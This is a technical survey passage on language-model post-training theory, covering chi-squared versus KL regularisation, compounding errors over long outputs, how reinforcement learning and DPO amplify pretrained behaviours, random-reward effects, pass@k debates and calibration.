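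$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\star}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\star}}{\beta} + \beta\,\frac{V_{\max}^2e^{4R_{\max}}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies training could choose from, and $V_{\max}$ bounds the differences between the rewards they imply. The coefficient now also averages over prompts. Choosing β for a particular target leaves only the first term. The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, and that the policy class contains the optimum.

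The coefficient $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^\star}$ in this bound describes only the target policy. The guarantees for DPO depend on the worst coefficient of any policy in the class, so the data would have to cover even undesirable policies. The difference comes from how much each penalty lets a single score change a response's probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 10, the KL optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The chi-squared optimum can multiply it by at most 11, so a rare, nonsensical response stays rare even if the reward model scores it highly.

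Good responses that the base model rarely produces also stay rare after fine-tuning. At that β, the chi-squared penalty lets the probability of a right answer rise from 0.1% to at most 1.1%. The reward scores can't distinguish a rare right answer from a wrong answer that is scored too high, so a method that limits one must also limit the other. Raising β relaxes the limit, but this is safe only with a more accurate reward model. If the base model is half as likely to produce the right answer, the reward model's mean squared error must also be halved to keep the same guarantee.

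How well reward optimisation can correct a base model's errors of omission therefore depends largely on how good responses are recognised. If a program can check answers reliably, the reward error is close to zero, and finding a rare good answer mainly takes more computation. If a learned model has to judge the answers, more computation can make the results worse. It is then better to make good responses more common before optimising, by adding demonstrations to the training data or finding a prompt that elicits them. Demonstrations supply the probability on the right answers that reward optimisation lacks here, as well as the samples the reward model needs to learn to score them.

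## Errors that accumulate over long outputs

A model that picks a wrong token once in every thousand looks almost perfect when tested one token at a time. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, however, its chance of making no errors is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Over 10,000 tokens, only about one response in 22,000 would be free of errors. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers, including Yann LeCun, who have speculated that accumulating errors are a fundamental limitation of models that generate text one token at a time.

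The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they may cluster. If 2% of responses contain 50 errors each and the other 98% contain none, the rate is still one per thousand tokens. The calculation also treats every error as final, although a model can get a sum wrong and correct it on the next line.

However, the calculation is too optimistic in assuming that the error rate stays the same after a mistake, when the model is continuing its own flawed text. Pretraining and SFT both use teacher forcing, which means that the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, not from its own output. Training therefore never shows the model how an error at one step would affect the next (*Controllable AI*, 2026). This mismatch between training and generation is called exposure bias. One remedy, scheduled sampling, gradually replaces the true text with the model's own output during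 training. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* that researchers still disagree about how much exposure bias matters in practice.

### Compounding error in imitation learning

The theory of compounding error comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns to act by copying an expert. A self-driving car that drifts towards the kerb ends up in a position that its expert driver was never in, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on the resulting loss in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. The bound grows with the square of the horizon $H$, the number of steps in the task. For a language model, $H$ is the number of tokens in the response.

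The square comes from adding up the steps each mistake can spoil. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate in situations the expert encounters. At each step, the learner has about an $\varepsilon$ chance of making its first mistake, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong. A mistake at the start spoils $H$ steps and one at the end spoils a single step, so the expected number of wrong steps is roughly $\varepsilon H^2/2$ when $\varepsilon H$ is small, which is within the formal bound of $\varepsilon H^2$.

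*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which the number of errors in sequence prediction grows quadratically with the length of the sequence. His formula fits a model that has to repeat one bit and does so by copying its previous output, with a chance $\varepsilon$ of flipping it at each step. With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, the model makes one mistake on average if it always sees the correct previous bit. If it copies its own output, it gets about 284 bits wrong on average, because after a flip every bit is wrong until another flip reverses it.

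Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also show that the ability to recover from mistakes limits the learner's extra cost. If no single mistake adds more than $u$ to the total cost once the expert takes over, the extra cost is at most $uH\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger, lowers this rate by running the learner, asking the expert what to do in each situation the learner reaches, and retraining on all the answers collected so far.

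*Projected Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to hard problems by training on correct targets close to the learner's own attempts. One term in its error bound grows linearly with $H$ when the corrections are small and quadratically when they are at their largest. The proof assumes a reward for every token, but the experiments check only the final answer.

### Why length need not matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary training can avoid this amplification. The older analysis counted mistakes step by step. They studied the logarithmic loss that language models use, and compared whole outputs using the squared Hellinger distance,

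$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_o\left(\sqrt{P(o)}-\sqrt{Q(o)}\right)^2,$$

which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no outputs in common. Let $\Pi$ be the class of models that training can choose from, and suppose that it contains the true distribution $P^\star$. After training on $n$ independent sequences, the learned distribution $\hat P$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

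$$D_H^2(\hat P,P^\star)\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This bound does not depend on response length, and neither does the corresponding guarantee for the coverage profile. With a million candidate models, 10,000 training sequences and a $\delta$ of 1%, the squared distance is at most 0.0037. If a grader scores whole responses from 0 to 1, the model's average score can fall below the true distribution's by at most the square root of 0.0037, or about 0.06, whether responses have 100 tokens or 100,000.

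A longer training sequence gives a candidate model more chances to make mistakes, but it also provides more evidence for rejecting that model. When the expert has one right action at every step, the guaranteed upper bound on the chance of any mistake in the whole response doesn't depend on its length, so the bound on the error rate per token falls as the training sequences get longer. The opening calculation held the rate at 0.1%, which makes sense for a model asked to write far more than it saw in training, but not for one trained on responses as long as those it writes.

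The guarantee works best when the model uses the same weights at every position, as transformers do. With separate weights for each position, $\ln|\Pi|$ would grow with $H$. The total score must also stay bounded. If every token can earn up to one point, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss to a fixed number of points per response grows with length, in the worst case linearly for a deterministic expert and quadratically for a random one. The number needed to keep the loss to a fixed fraction of the maximum score does not grow.

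In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not significantly widen the gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's. But longer sequences did widen it when a transformer had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, which they attribute to the more complex network that longer sequences required. Long documents are probably more like the bracket task, because a writer has more to keep track of as the text goes on.

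### When no model in the class is exactly right

No network of limited size is likely to match the distribution of all text on the internet exactly, and a small model may be unable to copy the larger one that wrote its training examples. The model class is then misspecified, which means that even its best member has some error that more data cannot remove. The approximation ratio $C$ measures how much training can magnify this error:

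$$D_H^2(\hat P,P^\star)\le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2(P^\pi,P^\star)+\text{an error that vanishes with more data}.$$

If the ratio were 1, training on enough data would produce a model as good as the best in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for next-token prediction with the logarithmic loss, the ratio can grow in proportion to $H$. When the best model has a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$, training may choose one whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2H$, up to a constant ceiling.

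Jiang and colleagues give an example with one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. Each response is 10,000 bits long. For almost every prompt, the right response is a series of fair coin flips, but for one prompt in 10,000 it is all ones. Raising $\theta$ from 0 to 1 increases the probability that each bit is a one from 50% to 73% on the rare prompt, and from 50% to 50.25% on the others.

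At $\theta=0$, the model is perfect on ordinary prompts and fails on the rare one, so its squared distance from the truth is about 0.0002. Training results in $\theta=1$ because this lowers the loss on the rare prompt by about 3,800 nats, or 0.38 averaged over all prompts, and raises the average loss on ordinary prompts by only 0.125. The model still has practically no chance of writing 10,000 ones in a row, but its ordinary responses contain 5,025 ones on average instead of 5,000, a shift of half a standard deviation. The squared distance rises to about 0.06, some 300 times larger. If quality is scored from 0 to 1, the worst possible drop in average quality rises from 0.0001 to about 0.2.

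Exposure bias does not contribute to the errors in this example, because each bit is independent of the ones before it. More data would not help. The logarithmic loss adds up over all 10,000 tokens of the rare response, while a grader can count that response as wrong only once. A lower loss here comes with worse results on the common problems, rather than on the rarer ones as in the graph experiment described earlier.

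Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that error grows with sequence length $H$ because of the distance used to measure it. KL divergence adds up exactly over tokens, which lets them prove that training gets within a constant factor of the lowest KL divergence in the model class, however long the sequences are. Length affects only the error due to limited data, which is of order $H/n$ and shrinks as the amount of data $n$ grows.

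This is consistent with the result of Rohatgi and colleagues. In the coin example, $\theta=1$ has a KL divergence of 0.44 from the truth and $\theta=0$ has 0.69, so training finds the best model by that measure. But $\theta=1$ is worse than $\theta=0$ for nearly every prompt. Xu and colleagues point out that a KL divergence of $K$ limits the loss on a bounded score to $\sqrt{K/2}$, but that limit is 0.47 here, so the guarantee is weak. Hellinger distance is the better guide when people judge whole responses, although KL divergence describes more directly what training minimises.

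### What better algorithms could achieve

The data contain enough information to avoid amplification. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the ρ-estimator achieves a constant approximation ratio. For each training sequence, it takes the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the entire sequence, and passes that ratio through a function that stays between −1 and 1. One badly predicted sequence therefore can't outweigh thousands of others, as it did in the coin example. But the method has to find the model that does best against its strongest rival in the class, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently for large classes.

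Computation is therefore the obstacle. Rohatgi and colleagues show that any method that fits the model one position at a time can have a ratio proportional to $H$, even with unlimited data. The best model in their construction has a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$, so this proof does not show that the resulting error is large. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can make the ratio grow more slowly than every power of $H$ and the number of parameters. That left open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve a smaller power of $H$, such as $\sqrt{H}$.

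Jiang and colleagues answered this question in November 2026 with an efficient algorithm that achieves the square root. For a model with $d$ parameters and any target accuracy $\varepsilon$, it returns a model that satisfies, with high probability,

$$D_H^2(\hat P,P^\star)\le\varepsilon+C'\min\{d,\sqrt H\}\cdot\min_{\theta}D_H^2(P_\theta,P^\star),$$

where $C'$ is a universal constant. When $d$ is larger than $\sqrt H$, the algorithm gives less weight to training sequences that pull unusually hard on the parameters. Reducing their influence too much would also remove information that the optimisation needs, so the algorithm mixes back some of the ordinary gradient, in proportion to a number $\tau$. If $\alpha$ measures how much of the data the best model fits badly, the remaining error is of order $\alpha/\tau+\tau H\alpha$. This is smallest at $\tau=1/\sqrt H$, where both terms equal $\alpha\sqrt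 H$.

They also prove that, unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomised solutions, no polynomial-time algorithm that must return a model from the class can guarantee a ratio below some constant times $\sqrt H$ for every number of parameters. At 10,000 tokens, $\sqrt H$ is 100, so even the best possible guarantee for such an algorithm allows considerable amplification.

The theorems assume that there are only two tokens, that training adjusts a linear layer on top of fixed features, and that every next-token probability stays between about 12% and 88%. Real language models have many thousands of tokens, learn their own features, and often give one token nearly all the probability, so neither the guarantee nor the limit applies to them directly. It also remains open whether an efficient algorithm could do better by returning a model from outside the class, or when $d$ is much smaller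 than $\sqrt H$.

### What carries over to post-training

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the theorems about that loss also apply to SFT, with the distribution of example responses as the target. But they describe the model with the lowest loss on the examples, and SFT is a short run from pretrained weights that may stop well before reaching that model. It is therefore reasonable to infer, but not proven, that a few long demonstrations a model can't imitate could make its ordinary responses worse. The theorems also don't show whether SFT reduces or increases an error that pretraining has already amplified.

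Rohatgi and colleagues train several models on separate portions of the data and choose among them with the ρ-estimator, which takes little computation when there are only a few candidates. The same comparison could help developers choose between SFT checkpoints, though the proof covers only models trained on separate portions of the data.

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that should help. The model trains on responses it wrote itself, so it learns from situations that its own mistakes create. The reward also usually applies to the whole response, so a long failure need not count for more than a short one. The hardness results concern algorithms that learn only from demonstrations, so reinforcement learning may do better because the reward provides extra information. But improvement isn't guaranteed, and a reward model can still give higher scores to the wrong responses.

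Long responses also make reinforcement learning harder. If only error-free responses earned a reward, the model in the opening calculation would earn one about once in 22,000 responses of 10,000 tokens each, too rarely for most training runs to have anything to reinforce. A checker that grades only the final answer also rewards responses in which the model made a mistake and corrected it, so training can strengthen recovery. To test whether it has, researchers could insert the same mistake into partial responses and compare how often the model recovers before and after training.

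## Which pretrained behaviours reinforcement learning strengthens

A base model can usually answer the same question in several ways. It may solve a word problem in prose or in code, carefully or carelessly. Reinforcement learning makes some of these behaviours more common and others less common, and any flaws that accompany the strengthened behaviours become more common too. Tracing a strengthened behaviour to its origin is usually difficult because few developers publish their pretraining data.

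### A contest between formats

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, got round this by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included different amounts of three sets of worked problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions in code, each in its own recognisable style, and OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in prose. They then ran reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the format.

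The models still converged on one format. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets wrote almost only TinyGSM-style code by the end of its first pass through the problems, and its accuracy rose fastest during the switch. Its pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training.

Reinforcement learning usually settled on the most accurate format, but not always. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and ended with TinyGSM, which was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the number of times OpenMathInstruct1 appeared in pretraining. The new model began with a similar split, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but it ended with OpenMathInstruct1 and was less accurate than the first model. They call this result a failure mode.

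Model size also affected the result. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets converged on prose, which was its rarest format at the start and less accurate than its TinyGSM code. The model still ended up more accurate than the small model with the same pretraining. Initial accuracy doesn't measure how much a format can improve, so it can't reliably predict which format a model will converge on.

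The reweighting formula doesn't predict such a complete takeover on a single prompt. Suppose TinyGSM answers to a prompt are right 40% of the time and OpenMathInstruct1 answers 20% of the time. Because all correct answers earn the same reward, the formula can at most double the odds of TinyGSM over OpenMathInstruct1, however large β is. A model that started with 28% TinyGSM and 62% OpenMathInstruct1 would still use both formats about equally. But a network shares its weights across prompts, so it can learn to prefer one format in general. If that format earns more reward on average, its share can keep growing until it replaces the others.

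When reinforcement learning favours one answer format over another, it can also spread a flaw that is more common in that format, even if the flaw has no effect on the reward. Suppose 8% of answers in the favoured format contain the flaw, compared with 2% in the other. If the model starts by using both formats equally and ends up using only the favoured one, the share of answers with the flaw rises from 5% to 8%.

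Making the KL penalty ten times stronger preserved some of the small model's prose answers, while pass@1 was similar and pass@64 remained stable. Training can also keep several habits if each suits different prompts. *Select and Improve* taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve puzzles in an unfamiliar arithmetic by working either forwards from the starting number or backwards from the result. After SFT, the model chose between the two methods at random and solved 47% of the harder puzzles. Reinforcement learning raised this to 96%, mainly by teaching the model to use the method that suited each puzzle. Models that had learned only one method hardly improved on the puzzles it didn't suit. GSM8K problems are much more alike, which may be why a single format took over when models were trained on them. Training could also confine a flaw to the prompts where it earns a reward.

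### How common a behaviour must be at the start

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, directly controlled the starting probability of their target behaviour, reciting a particular film quotation. They made a "boosted" version of each model by fine-tuning it on data in which a fifth of the examples were the quotation. Then they ran reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, given only for the exact words.

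| Model | Original: before | Original: after | Boosted: before | Boosted: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The original Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quotation. Clay and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7B as a failure, although its rate rose twentyfold and might have kept rising in a longer run. These models differ in size and training as well as in starting probability, so the boosted versions are better evidence of the effect of starting probability. The original Qwen3-1.7B reached only 10%, but the version boosted to start at 14% almost always gave the quotation after training.

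There is no universal threshold, however. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one competition mathematics problem in 3.9% of samples, and sparse rewards raised this only to 10.2%. Qwen2-7B had started slightly lower on the quotation and reached nearly 100%. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the OLMo family, that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. With the same reward for right answers, the best runs reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other.

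A dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress, made low starting probabilities much less of an obstacle. When Clay and colleagues scored responses by how few edits would turn them into the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. For the competition problem, a language model awarded credit for each of five parts of the known solution, and the success rate rose from 3.9% to 92%. If a solution has five steps and the model has a 10% chance of taking each, the full solution appears once in 100,000 samples, but the first step appears once in ten. Once training has made that step common, the model produces the second step often enough for training to reinforce it too.

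Dense rewards didn't always work. The team trained a version of the model to avoid the right answer to the competition problem. With a dense reward, this version learned many of the intermediate steps but still gave no right answers in 128 samples. For the successful runs, the team built the reward from the solution to that one problem, which is hard to do in general.

Reward models give graded scores, which could also make rare flaws easier for training to reach. If each slightly more confident answer scores a little higher, training could move in small steps from mild overstatement to claims the base model almost never made.

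### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. The share of answers in which the model reasoned by writing code, without running it, rose from 65% to over 90%. The covariance formula predicts no change in any behaviour under random rewards, because every response has the same expected reward. Random rewards often brought no gains in Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

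Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can favour what the model already tends to write because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by more than a set proportion, commonly 20%. A token with a probability of 85% can never reach this limit, because a 20% rise would take it past 100%, but a token at 1% reaches it at 1.2%.

Other researchers dispute this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains from random rewards to the model's accuracy, since a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. The model may also have seen the test problems in its training data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. The paper also reports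 that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

Clay and colleagues show that the effect of random rewards also depends on the prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics after training with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 varied chat prompts, it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. The varied prompts did much more harm to an SFT version of OLMo 3. Its outputs became more random, and its scores for mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions all collapsed together. With the 100 mathematics prompts, its outputs became slightly less random, but its score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points.

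One proposed explanation is that training on a few similar prompts makes a model more certain of the answer it would already have given, which helps only if that answer is right. This fits the results for Qwen but not for OLMo 3, which was right 86% of the time before training, so greater certainty alone should have helped it. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of prompt variety, because the two sets of prompts differed in size and the model saw each prompt in the smaller set far more often.

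Mao and colleagues provide the best evidence that the starting model matters. They trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in midtraining, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. On responses from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. On responses from the later checkpoint, they gained 13.7 and 2.9 points respectively. The responses and rewards therefore can't explain why the later checkpoint gained more. Prior exposure to the test problems is also an unlikely explanation, because the team generated new ones.

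Averages hide how widely the effects of random rewards vary. One run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but across twelve midtraining checkpoints the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Reporting the best run is therefore misleading, because identifying it requires the correct answers, which the training never used.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction alone may have led the model to produce its usual mathematical working, which random rewards could then reinforce.

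Reinforcement learning can amplify a pretrained habit even when the reward carries no information. If a flaw grows during reinforcement learning, developers shouldn't assume that the reward favoured it. They could repeat the run several times with random rewards on the same prompts and see whether the flaw still grows.

### Pushing down unlikely responses

DPO is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, since it trains on fixed pairs of responses, but it can also strengthen habits that nobody chose. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the mechanism the squeezing effect. A model turns scores into probabilities, and a training step of size η that pushes down a rejected response $y^-$ changes the scores by

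$$\Delta z(y^-) = -\eta\,(1-\pi(y^-)), \qquad \Delta z(y) = \eta\,\pi(y)\ \text{ for every other } y.$$

When a training step lowers the probability of a rejected response, the most likely of the other responses gains the most probability. The table gives an example in which the model's most likely response is wrong. It compares one large step (η = 2) against the rejected response with the same step against the most likely response.

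| Response | At the start | After pushing down the rejected response | After pushing down the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong favourite | 70% | 87% | 48% |
| Preferred by raters | 20% | 9% | 37% |
| Another response | 9% | 3% | 13% |
| Rejected by raters | 1% | 0.04% | 1.3% |

The rejected response had a probability of only 1%, but the preferred response's probability fell by eleven percentage points. If training instead lowers the probability of the model's most likely response, every other response becomes more likely.

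DPO also pushes the preferred response up. If both responses were single tokens after the same prompt, this upward push would cancel the squeeze exactly, and only the scores of those two tokens would change. In longer responses, most tokens in one response follow different text from those in the other, so the two pushes do not cancel.

Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 5,000 preference pairs. The probability of nearly every response they tracked fell, including the preferred ones. They also measured sequences formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response. Over eight passes through the data, the average log-probability of these sequences rose from −113 to −63, faster than the preferred responses' log-probability had risen during SFT. Probability had moved to tokens that were already most likely, which raters had not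 endorsed. The experiment didn't test whether those tokens were wrong, and this squeezing would help a model whose most likely tokens were right.

The effect is strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely, as it often is when another model or a person wrote it. Ren and Sutherland therefore tried SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. Before DPO, a ChatGPT judge slightly preferred the model trained only on preferred responses. After four passes of DPO, it preferred the model trained on both in 69% of comparisons, and a Claude judge did so in 60%.

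*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* later traced the squeezing effect to updates along directions in which the loss curves steeply. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extended the analysis to GRPO. Because GRPO samples its responses from the current model, the ones whose probability it lowers are usually not very unlikely to begin with.

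### The dispute over new abilities

All these results involve habits that the base model already had. Whether reinforcement learning can do more than reweight such habits depends on what counts as new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so they ask what a model can solve in a realistic number of attempts.

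Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. For 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, they found at least one response with valid working, and passing a set of program tests by luck is nearly impossible. They concluded that RLVR made existing reasoning easier to sample, while training on a stronger model's answers could add new reasoning. They limited the claim to the methods of the time and expected longer training and better exploration to go further, so their results don't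 establish a limit for current systems.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. A training run typically samples eight responses per problem. If one is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate at least one of 256 attempts is practically certain to succeed. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that the model no longer solves some other problems. In their run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

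Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during the same run, though more became unsolvable. A few of the apparent gains may be luck, since 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. Training only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong was a better test, and it raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

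*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR can't learn from problems with no right answers to reinforce. Under GRPO, eight equally wrong answers give no learning signal. Chen, Zheng and colleagues instead penalised all the wrong answers. A plausible reason this helped is that it lowered the probability of the wrong answers the model favoured, leaving more for the rest, as in the last column of the table above. Their final method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's. The evidence comes from a single training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

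Reinforcement learning on harder problems can also strengthen a method that a model has already learned. *Select and Improve* first taught a model to work backwards on puzzles of two to five steps. Reinforcement learning on puzzles of six to nine steps then raised its success rate on long puzzles suited to that method from 39% to 96%, but reinforcement learning on short puzzles lowered it to 26%. Reinforcement learning helped the model solve several linked puzzles in a row only if the SFT data had included some linked pairs.

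*Primitives and Paths* tried to predict such outcomes from the base model. It taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, then tested them on chains of two to four operations. All three performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test chains in 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning left two of them at zero and raised the third, Gemma 3 1B, to 48%. Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once before reinforcement learning, according to the training logs, which may explain why it improved.

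Showing 100 worked chains to one of the other models, Qwen3-1.7B, before reinforcement learning made a large difference. Reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt success from 6% to 45% and its success within 64 attempts from 18% to 48%. So reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves in a realistic number of attempts when correct answers are initially rare but reachable. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that training strengthens behaviour where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

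The Gemma model had failed in all 9,600 attempts at the test chains, but it had succeeded a few times on the training prompts, and those successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on. A flaw could likewise be absent from thousands of test responses, appear occasionally on training prompts, and become more common if the reward favours it. Developers should therefore look for rare flaws on the prompts they will train on, as well as on a separate test set.

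## Calibration before and after post-training

Reinforcement learning can make a model give its most likely answers more often without making those answers more accurate. People who judge the model's reliability by its probabilities will then trust it too much. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

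Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Here is an example with 100 answers and three bins:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
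| 55% | 20 | 13 (65%) | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.11. It ignores the direction of errors, so the underconfidence in the top row and the overconfidence below it both increase the total. It also depends on how researchers draw the bins, and a model can score zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

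### Kinds of confidence

On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence can be measured as the probability it gives to a letter. Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers, because different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", split the probability of one answer. Researchers can combine the token probabilities, or they can sample the model many times, group the answers by meaning and use the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence. They can also ask the model how sure it is. Stated confidence matters most to users because they see only what the model writes.

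A model can be calibrated on one measure of confidence and not on another. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 when they read the probabilities of the answer letters, and 0.03 when they asked whether a given option was correct and read the probability of "true". It was 0.17 when they asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

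Some of the low ECE figures do not show that a model's confidence is useful. The base version of Gemma 3 4B was well calibrated on the "true" test, with an ECE of only 0.02, but its confidence was practically useless for identifying the right answer. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, was 0.188. A model that gave each of the four options 25% would have had a Brier score of 0.1875 and an ECE of zero.

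### Why log-loss rewards calibration and reward does not

Suppose a model can't tell 100 questions apart, of which 70 have the answer A and 30 have the answer B. Its log-loss is lowest, at 0.61, when it gives A a probability of 70%. Squaring the two probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one gives about 84% and 16%. A is still right 70% of the time, so the model is overconfident, and its loss rises to 0.68.

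If the model gets one point for each right answer it samples, it averages 0.58 points per question at 70/30, 0.64 at 84/16, and 0.70 if it always answers A. The reward is highest when the model is certain. In the reweighting formula for RLHF, A earns 0.4 more than B on average, so training multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.4\beta}$. A β of about 2.1 has the same effect as squaring the odds, and a β of 10 raises the probability of A to 99%. A benchmark that scores only the model's most likely answer would show no change.

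Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument about log-loss from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. If a base model is 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by making every phrasing of its most likely answer a little less likely. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds such adjustments when they are easy to learn. An adjustment is easy to learn, in their account, if the model can predict before it writes the first word how likely it is to give each answer.

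A model that has to work through a problem often can't tell in advance what its answer will be, so the theory predicts that writing out its reasoning will harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets and measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any of the three styles.

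### What changes after pretraining

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that RLHF had worsened the model's calibration. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the reports and model cards for nine newer releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OLMo 3. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers and fairly small open models.

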